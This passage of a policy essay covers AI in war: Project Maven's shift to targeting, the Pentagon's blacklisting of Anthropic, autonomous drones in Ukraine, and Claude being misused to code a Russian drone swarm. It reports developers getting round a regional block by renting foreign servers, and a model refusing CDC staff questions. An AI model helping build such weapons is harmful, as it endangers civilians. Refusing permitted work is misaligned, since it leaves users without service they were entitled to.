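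In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. It is some evidence that the release has not led to serious attacks, since WannaCry came only four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. But the evidence is not strong, because investigators can sometimes identify the people behind an attack but can rarely tell which model helped them write the code.

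Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them on their own machines without sending sensitive code to another company. AISI also found them much cheaper. A long simulated attack that cost about $85 with Claude Opus cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These lower prices help criminals as well as defenders such as hospital security teams.

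### Is a head start a form of withdrawal?

Project Glasswing was not a withdrawal in any of the four senses. Anthropic narrowed permission to use the capability for nine weeks and then widened it. It kept using the capability, did not delete the model, and never expected to keep other companies from developing the same thing. In June the newsletter writer Tom Uren was already arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that progress in open models had made the question of who should have Mythos irrelevant. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning, which Uren read as an admission that nobody could now confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

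But delay is more useful here than it was with the bomb. The Franck group could hope, at most, that postponing a demonstration would delay an arms race. A software company can use a delay to fix the flaws that a hacking model would look for, and each fix protects everyone who installs the update from every attacker. If Mozilla has already found and fixed everything in Firefox that a model like Mythos can detect, an attacker who downloads an equally capable model a few months later will find little. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further and predicts that defenders can win "decisively".

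That is plausible for a browser with a well-funded security team and users who update automatically. It also depends on the next model finding no flaws that the last one missed, and on programmers adding no new ones, both of which are unlikely. Defenders will need a new head start with each generation of models. They will get one only if the closed models stay ahead and their makers keep giving defenders access first, and no law requires either.

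## Project Maven, from video analysis to targeting

By 2017 American drones over Iraq and Syria were filming far more video than the military's analysts could watch. On 26 April Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, signed *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a US Department of Defense memorandum that created a team to automate some of this analysis. Its first task was to support the "Defeat-ISIS campaign", the war against Islamic State. The team was to label video, obtain algorithms to detect and classify objects in it, find computers to run them, and add the results to existing systems in 90-day rounds.

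The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and $70 million, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Analysts were using Maven against Islamic State before the end of 2017, whereas most Pentagon programmes take years to reach a battlefield. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, told a US Department of Defense writer that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. The software might label a truck, and a person then decided whether it mattered. Breaking Defense (2017) told its readers that Maven was not Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

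Islamic State was the occasion for the programme, but Work's stated reason was that the department had to use AI better to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". If the first rounds succeeded, the team was to bring similar technology to other areas of military intelligence. The memorandum set no end date, so it did not require a review of whether Maven should continue when Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019.

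### From labels to suggested targets

| Date | What Maven did | What people still decided | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Labelled objects in drone video | What the object was, and everything after that | Six staff, $70 million |
| From 2020 | Searched satellite images too, and proposed targets in Army exercises | Whether the target was real and whether to fire | One Army corps |
| February 2024 | Helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria | Whether to accept each target, which weapon to use, whether to strike | $480 million contract that May |
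| 2025 | Supported American commands and NATO's military headquarters | The same | Contract raised to about $1.3 billion; over 20,000 users |
| 2026 | Suggested and ranked targets in the war with Iran | The final decision to strike | Every American regional command |

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the most to turn Maven from an analyst's aid into a targeting system. In a series of exercises, its staff used the software to find targets in satellite images and passed the locations to artillery and aircraft. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the corps could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps moved its headquarters staff to Germany and used Maven to find Russian equipment for the Ukrainians.

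Palantir, an American data-analysis company, makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. It puts data from satellites, drones and ground sensors on one screen so that commanders can find, track and rank targets, as Particle.news' *Pentagon Names Palantir’s Maven a Program of Record* describes. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, about six months after drawing up its requirements.

On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a status that moves a system from short-term contracts to its own multi-year funding in the regular budget. Feinberg wrote that this would provide "stable funding" for sustained development, according to DefenseScoop (2026). He gave the department until the end of the fiscal year in September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for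 Maven Smart System transition* (2026) calls that deadline ambitious. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was already using the system and that the Pentagon wanted to use it to link sensors directly with the units that fire.

Maven now has the official standing that the Predator's lasers lacked after Kosovo. To end the programme, officials would have to cut an established budget line and find another way for every regional command to plan its operations.

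### How long people take to decide

A person still has to order each attack, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon. In February 2024 it helped find targets for more than 85 American strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that people checked every suggestion. She also said that in an exercise, software that recommended how to carry out an attack had often done worse than human planners.

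By 2026 Maven was doing more of the target ranking. It gave American forces real-time targeting and target priorities in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting that McNamee summarised for the news site Capital Brief. Fox News reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" there and that humans made the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

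American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets in advance and many officers worked at once, so each decision could take longer than that. A targeting officer in the XVIII Airborne Corps gave a better measure of decision time in 2024, when he told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At those rates, Maven cuts his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Other people, including lawyers and the commander, may still examine a target after he approves it.

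Reports from Gaza describe much shorter checks. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were all Israeli intelligence officers, and one said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' accounts are right, a rule that a person must approve each target can become a formality even if nobody changes it.

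### Whether faster targeting spares civilians

The military argues that Maven reduces mistakes by giving commanders better information. Before the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, a system that combined the drone video with other records might have shown that the driver worked for an aid organisation. In 2022 Larry Lewis, the analyst who studied drone strikes in Afghanistan, and his colleague Andrew Ilachinski proposed that the military use AI to notice civilians entering a target area and to recognise protected buildings. Software that saves staff time could also let them spend longer on difficult cases.

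Those benefits depend on what commanders do with the time. Suppose an officer who used to approve 30 targets an hour now approves 80. If his error rate stays the same, he approves 2.7 times as many wrong targets an hour. To keep that number from rising, his error rate would have to fall by more than 60%. If the list of targets in a war is fixed, the extra speed adds no mistakes. But a faster system usually makes a longer list possible, and the Pentagon wants Maven partly for that reason.

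In the published figures, Maven is less accurate than soldiers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The algorithms have probably improved since, and a person who checks the software's findings may do better than either alone. There is little public evidence on the most important question, whether strikes planned with Maven kill fewer civilians than comparable strikes planned without it.

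The war with Iran gave the military's critics their strongest example. On 28 February 2026 a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry held the United States responsible and traced the error to out-of-date target data. Old data can mislead people with or without AI, but software that assembles targets faster gives them less time to notice that the data is old. In 2025 the Pentagon had also moved to close its offices for reducing civilian harm, whose staff might have used the new tools for that purpose.

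### Google's exit

Google was one of Maven's first suppliers and worked on recognizing objects in drone video. Its staff learned of the contract in early 2018, and more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Google answered that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. This accurately described Maven's task at the time. But the employees objected that Google could not control what the military did with the technology later, and Maven's growth into a targeting system proved them right.

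About a dozen Google employees resigned. In June 2018 the company told its staff it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the next year, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work.

Google's exit caused the Pentagon little difficulty. Several companies could recognise objects in video, and the contract was small, reportedly worth $9 million to Google at first. Work's memorandum had also made the team responsible for labelling the data, so a new supplier did not have to start from nothing. Google served out its contract, which gave the Pentagon nine months to make other arrangements.

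The protest changed Google's policy for several years, but in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

Anthropic was harder to replace. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only one publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it could not issue commands to weapons. Claude summarised and sorted intelligence, including inside Maven.

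*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the best account of the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put such a clause in every AI contract.

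Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two restrictions.

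The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose but would not let a supplier decide, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no company would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

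Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is about accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Elected officials should decide how a country fights. But the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits as contract terms and was free to buy from another company. Thayer's argument is stronger where a supplier has become hard to replace, as Anthropic had, though the Pentagon was partly responsible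 for that.

OpenAI stepped in as a supplier, announcing an agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's two red lines. After protests from its staff and the public, OpenAI added limits on surveillance.

### Two court cases

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for it on 27 August 2026. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the law Hegseth cited was meant for adversaries who might sabotage a system. Officials had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that it lacked the access to do so. Once Anthropic delivers a finished model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The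 Pentagon controlled Claude on a classified network much as it would a missile it had bought, which was not true of the hosted Mythos Preview.

Judge Lin also observed that the government kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk. On 4 March the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Mythos to protect government systems.

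The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the blacklisting while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

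Katsas's concern still applies despite the finding that Anthropic has no remote control over Claude, because a model's training alone can lead it to refuse a request. This happened in 2025, when Claude refused to answer some questions from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, while the military had a version made for national security work. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it and would expect to find such refusals then.

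Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. For now the blacklisting remains valid under only one of the two laws.

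### Removing Claude

The president and Hegseth both gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and a Pentagon memorandum of 5 March set a 180-day limit, which ran out on 1 September. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The work was in getting security approval for each replacement and rebuilding the routines that staff had designed around Claude. Kahn, the former official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

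The Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the forces fighting Iran continued to use Claude after the president's order. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to begin replacing it in those operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

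On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, the BBC reported in an article that Prensa Libre reprinted as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The removal had taken a little over seven months.

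Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells Maven and has an interest in saying so, but Maven did keep working. The clearest harms from the Pentagon's dependence on Claude were the delay and the embarrassment of fighting a war with a product it had declared a security risk. The switch may also have made the software harder to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

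Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal kept Claude out of uses the company considered unsafe. Neither that refusal nor Google's earlier exit restricted Maven, because each supplier could withdraw only its own product.

Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and should keep several. That is sensible advice for any buyer, but it also means that the next supplier to ask for limits on military use will be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

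## Autonomous attack drones in the Ukraine war

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine often loses the video feed before the drone arrives because the enemy jams the radio signal. An officer who approves targets with Maven can at least see them, though he may have only 45 seconds for each. Both armies in Ukraine have responded to the jamming with software that can finish an attack without the pilot, and a few drones reportedly pick the target as well.

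The emergency that led to autonomous attack drones in Ukraine is real and ongoing. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, still occupies about a fifth of the country, and attacks it with thousands of drones every month. In most of the other cases, the threat that justified the weapon has passed, and what the government decided next is on record. Ukraine is still under attack, so it has yet to face the question of withdrawal.

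### How jamming moves the decision into software

The typical attack drone of this war is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, a method called first-person view, and steers the drone into a vehicle, a dugout or a soldier. This takes two radio links, one for video from the drone and one for commands to it. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies so that the drone cannot pick out the commands.

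In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, and a jammer of equal power sits on the target tank 100 metres away, the jammer is 100 times closer and its signal reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. Pilots are therefore most likely to lose control in the last few hundred metres, when aim matters most.

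Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot still chooses the target, flying until it appears on the screen and then marking it. The software keeps the marked object in view and steers towards it, even if the radio link is lost.

Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the cost per hit from about $3,300 to $800. These are estimates, not trial results, and the real gain must vary with the weather, the target and the pilot. An army short of soldiers and ammunition would find it hard to refuse even half that improvement.

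Terminal guidance solves the problem only if the pilot marks the target before losing contact. If the link fails several kilometres out, before the pilot has done so, the software has to find a target by itself. If there is no link from the start, the drone also has to navigate alone, often without satellite signals, which both armies jam. Engineers can load pictures of the terrain beforehand so that the software can navigate by comparing them with the ground below.

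Each step puts more time between the last human decision and the explosion. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a truck the operator marked at that distance is still the same target when the drone reaches it. If the drone loses contact at launch and has 30 kilometres to fly, it arrives 18 minutes after anyone could last control it, and a family could have driven into the area by then.

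Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both sides have used large numbers of drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it does not suit every mission, but its use weakens the claim that jamming forces an army to hand the decision to software.

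### From piloted drone to autonomous weapon

| Stage | What a person decides | What the software decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted throughout | The target and the course, until impact | Nothing about the target | Ordinary first-person-view drones, fibre-optic drones |
| Terminal guidance | Which object to hit, before contact is lost | How to reach it | Lock-on systems used by both armies |
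| Assisted recognition | Whether to accept a target the software has proposed | Which objects look like targets | Semi-autonomous drones of both armies |
| Autonomous weapon | The area and the types of target, before launch | Which object to hit | The 2024 test near Bakhmut; the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia |

A basic Shahed does not fit on this scale, because it has no pilot but does not look for a target either.

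Until now, armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator has already chosen, according to *NYT*, the exiled Russian news site Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, agrees that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

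Claims that drones could select or attack targets without human oversight predate the best-known incidents. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had used its Scout drone to attack vehicles without human oversight, on a small scale. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets itself. The public had to rely on one interested party for each claim, the drone's manufacturer in 2023 and an enemy's intelligence service in 2025.

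The stages in the table overlap in hardware. A drone with terminal guidance already has a camera, a processor and software that follows an object across the picture. Turning it into an autonomous weapon may take little more than new software, though software that can reliably tell a target from everything else is much harder to write than software that follows a marked one.

### The test near Bakhmut

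On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about an attack two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no connection to an operator, and onboard AI software searched for and attacked targets. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Pilots then inspected the area with ordinary drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

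Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, while UNITED24 Media places it near Bakhmut. The towns are close together, so both can be right. The developers used the name "Terminator mode" for the setting that cut the link and released the drones.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence to date that drones have killed soldiers without a person involved in the decision, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. He works in the industry that makes the drones, so he benefits from claims that they work. But he was describing something that Ukraine's own rules forbid, which gives some reason to doubt that he invented it.

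The ten quadcopters sent back no video, so nobody saw what they attacked or in what order. The inspection flight showed dead or wounded men and a damaged truck. The pilots could reasonably infer that the quadcopters were responsible, but artillery and ordinary drones were also striking the area every day.

The claim has become more definite as it has been repeated. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), published in November, changed "a couple of soldiers" to at least two dead combatants and did not warn that only one man had reported them. An earlier claim changed in the same way. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which it described as able to attack without a data link, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. Many news reports called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although the panel had not established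 that the drones were operating autonomously or that they had killed anyone.

The test was probably real, but it probably did not lead to much further use, since two years passed without reports of Ukrainian forces using such drones routinely. It is only weak evidence of how well the drones work. Ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, a hit rate of at most 30% if each hit took one drone. That is well below Bondar's estimate for autonomous navigation, but one trial with ten drones is too small to support a comparison.

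### Ukraine's rule on human verification

The Defence Ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media. Small Wars Journal instead reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would ban terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use every day, so UNITED24 Media's version is more likely to be right.

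A pilot cannot verify a target once the radio link is lost. With terminal guidance, the pilot can still follow the spirit of the rule by checking and marking the target before the link fails. A drone that has to find its own target after losing contact cannot comply at all. The rule therefore allows software to overcome jamming in the last few hundred metres but not further out, where it would also be valuable.

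It is unclear how binding the rule is. UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, which suggests that a minister could change the rule without parliament. Nobody has said publicly whether the rule was in force when Kokhanovskyy's drones flew, or whether tests are exempt. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. It adds that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

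Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, so their approval means little. This is a fair criticism of assisted recognition, where the software proposes a target and a tired operator has seconds to object, and the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender support it. The criticism is much weaker for terminal guidance, where the pilot finds the target and the software only follows it.

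Hoskins does not conclude that Ukraine should stop. He says people facing an existential threat will use whatever means they have, and that international law will always conflict with that to some extent. Whether such a threat justifies autonomous weapons is a separate question from whether the rule works.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the large southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, a cheap model called the Molniya. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Bondar calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system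 killing civilians.

According to the Ukrainian investigators, people sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software was then supposed to pick out a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded beside it.

The investigators rely on several pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator | No pilot was steering |
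| About six flew together and none transmitted a radio signal | No pilot was watching |
| Pictures of the terrain were stored on board | The drone could navigate by itself |
| Code listed the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack | The drone could select a target |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots, was on board | The drone had enough computing power for both |

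Only the drone's code shows that it was an autonomous weapon, since a basic Shahed also flies without a pilot and a cruise missile can also navigate by stored terrain. The investigators could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted the computer, but they have not published it. Outsiders therefore have to trust the reading of investigators whose country is at war with the drone's makers.

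New York Times reporters saw and photographed the Nvidia computers in two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the newspaper did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that Russia was flying this type of drone at Zaporizhzhia is therefore strong, but the evidence about that particular drone is somewhat weaker. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones on the city since May.

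It is less clear how far autonomy caused the deaths. The drone hit the wrong place because it flew badly, and a human pilot might have avoided the building and reached the propane tanks, which could have killed more people. Russian operators had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that they "selected a target category, not a victim", which makes it hard to say in law who intended the deaths. But the same is true of a crew that fires a Shahed at a power station without knowing who is on shift. However, the software removed any chance that someone would see the people near the building and turn the drone aside.

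The chip matters most to how these weapons spread. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and anyone can buy one for a civilian robot. Nvidia says it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track each one through resellers. On 12 August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same computer in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings showed that it had been made in March 2025, three years after Western countries imposed sweeping export restrictions. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) treats the chip as an example of how hard it is to keep technology from America's adversaries. Washington could press Israel over the Harpy, but it has no comparable way to recall a mass-market computer.

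### Writing drone software with Claude

An autonomous weapon needs software as well as a computer, and writing that software once took a specialised team. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In six of them, people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

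One of the Russian groups was developing a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that the developers used Claude's coding tool to write and test programs that would let the drones coordinate, recognise targets and detonate without a person's approval. "Person" was one of the target classes. The developers trained the recognition software on captured combat footage from Ukraine and had it sort detected objects into friendly and enemy, with Russian equipment classed as friendly. Telling the two sides apart reliably would be difficult, since both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

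Anthropic concluded that the developers were freelancers who took civilian and military contracts, rather than an arm of the Russian state. They used eight of their nine accounts only for work unrelated to weapons. Some appeared to have ties to a regional university and to a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They claimed to have money from the Defence Ministry and from Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which funds military technology, but Anthropic could not verify this.

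The Insider describes code, simulations and a demonstration target in the Donetsk region, but no attack, so its report is not evidence that the swarm ever flew. It is better evidence that such a project now needs few people. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that a year earlier the models would have been worse at optimising a drone or a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful and its monitoring as effective, but it was also admitting that a weapons project had used its product since mid-May.

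Anthropic banned the accounts. The developers had already evaded its block on Russian users by renting servers abroad, and they could have continued with an open-weight model.

Russia has also tried to steal Ukrainian drone technology. The same Anthropic report describes hackers, apparently from a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence, who used Claude in attacks on Ukrainian and European targets. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and they took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. The thefts happened while Ukraine's government was still deciding which allies could buy its drone technology.

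### Interceptors

Some of Ukraine's autonomous drones target other drones rather than people or vehicles. These interceptors are small and fast, and they ram or blow up incoming drones. Ukraine needs them because Russia launches more Shaheds than Ukraine could afford to shoot down with missiles. UNITED24 Media reports that interceptors have a best-case success rate of 95% with AI assistance and account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills. Across all defences, Ukraine's success rate against Shahed-type drones in November was 82%.

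The case for letting software decide is far stronger for interceptors. An incoming Shahed has nobody on board, flies in an open sky with few civilian objects of its size, and leaves the defender little time. In these respects it resembles the radar that the Harpy attacks. A mistake can still be serious, because software might take a friendly drone or, in the worst case, a light aircraft for a Shahed. Ukraine requires a person to verify the target for interceptors too.

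Interceptors are also close to what Jervis meant by a purely defensive weapon, since they destroy things that have already entered the defender's airspace. Their technology is harder to classify, because the same camera, processor and tracking software can be used in a strike drone. The main change is what the software is trained to recognise. A government can easily write a rule that allows autonomous interceptors and forbids autonomous strike drones, but it has to inspect the software to know whether anyone is obeying it.

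The Gulf states, which Iran attacked with Shaheds this year, are among the most likely customers for Ukrainian air defence exports. They would be buying protection against a proven threat, along with much of the know-how for attack drones.

### The export ban and the Drone Deals

After the invasion, Ukraine in effect closed its arms industry to foreign buyers. The law required manufacturers to deliver their entire output to the country's own forces (Adamowski, 2026, *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*). For more than four years, this requirement limited the legal spread of Ukrainian weapons, probably more effectively than an arms-control treaty would have.

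The industry then outgrew the budget. Ukraine makes over 4 million drones a year and could double that with enough money, according to Euronews' *Ukraine launches 'transparent mechanism' allowing partner countries to buy weapons, Kyiv says* (2026). Vadym Ivchenko, an opposition member of parliament, told Adamowski that the army's needs come first and only the surplus should be exported, but that further delay would leave factories idle, "an unacceptable luxury during wartime". His argument is good because foreign orders would help pay for the factories Ukraine depends on. It also means that companies founded to meet a wartime emergency now need customers in countries that don't face one.

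President Zelensky has responded with a series of agreements called Drone Deals. *Drone Deal*, a notice that Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council published on 2 July 2026, reports that six ten-year agreements have been signed and that more than 20 other states are considering one. Latvia signed on 9 June, and other signatories are in Europe and the Middle East. Sweden has signed a preparatory declaration, and Finland has discussed a deal.

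Under the agreements, Ukrainian soldiers advise the partner's forces, and companies can export weapons that have worked in combat or set up production in the partner's country. The agreements also include joint projects in fields such as cyber defence and satellites. Production abroad matters most for withdrawal, because Ukraine could not stop a partner that had a factory and trained engineers unless the contract gave it a way to halt production. Iran likewise could not stop Russia once Russia was making its own Shaheds.

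On 1 July the government also created a faster licensing procedure. Normally an application goes to the defence and foreign ministries and three intelligence and security services, and then an interagency commission decides. Under the fast track, if all five bodies agree and the product is not on a list of critical weapons, the export control service can issue the permit without the commission. The time limit falls from 90 days to 30.

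The fast track had produced no permits by the beginning of October, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026), an interview with the commission's new chairman, Davyd Aloian. Part of the delay was political. The Security Council's secretary was replaced over the summer, and his deputy, who chaired the commission, left with him. The commission did no work for more than a month. Aloian took over on 9 September.

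In July an unnamed source told Reuters that six Ukrainian companies had permission to export about 100 drones each to the United States for Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition to find cheap attack drones that American factories can make in quantity (The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine agrees to export drones to US for Pentagon plan, source says*). Ukraine produces that total of about 600 drones in less than an hour and a half. The Pentagon wants to test them, and the results may influence how it spends the billion dollars it plans to put into small attack drones over two years. A joint design by the Ukrainian company Skyfall and the British company Skycutter had already won the first round.

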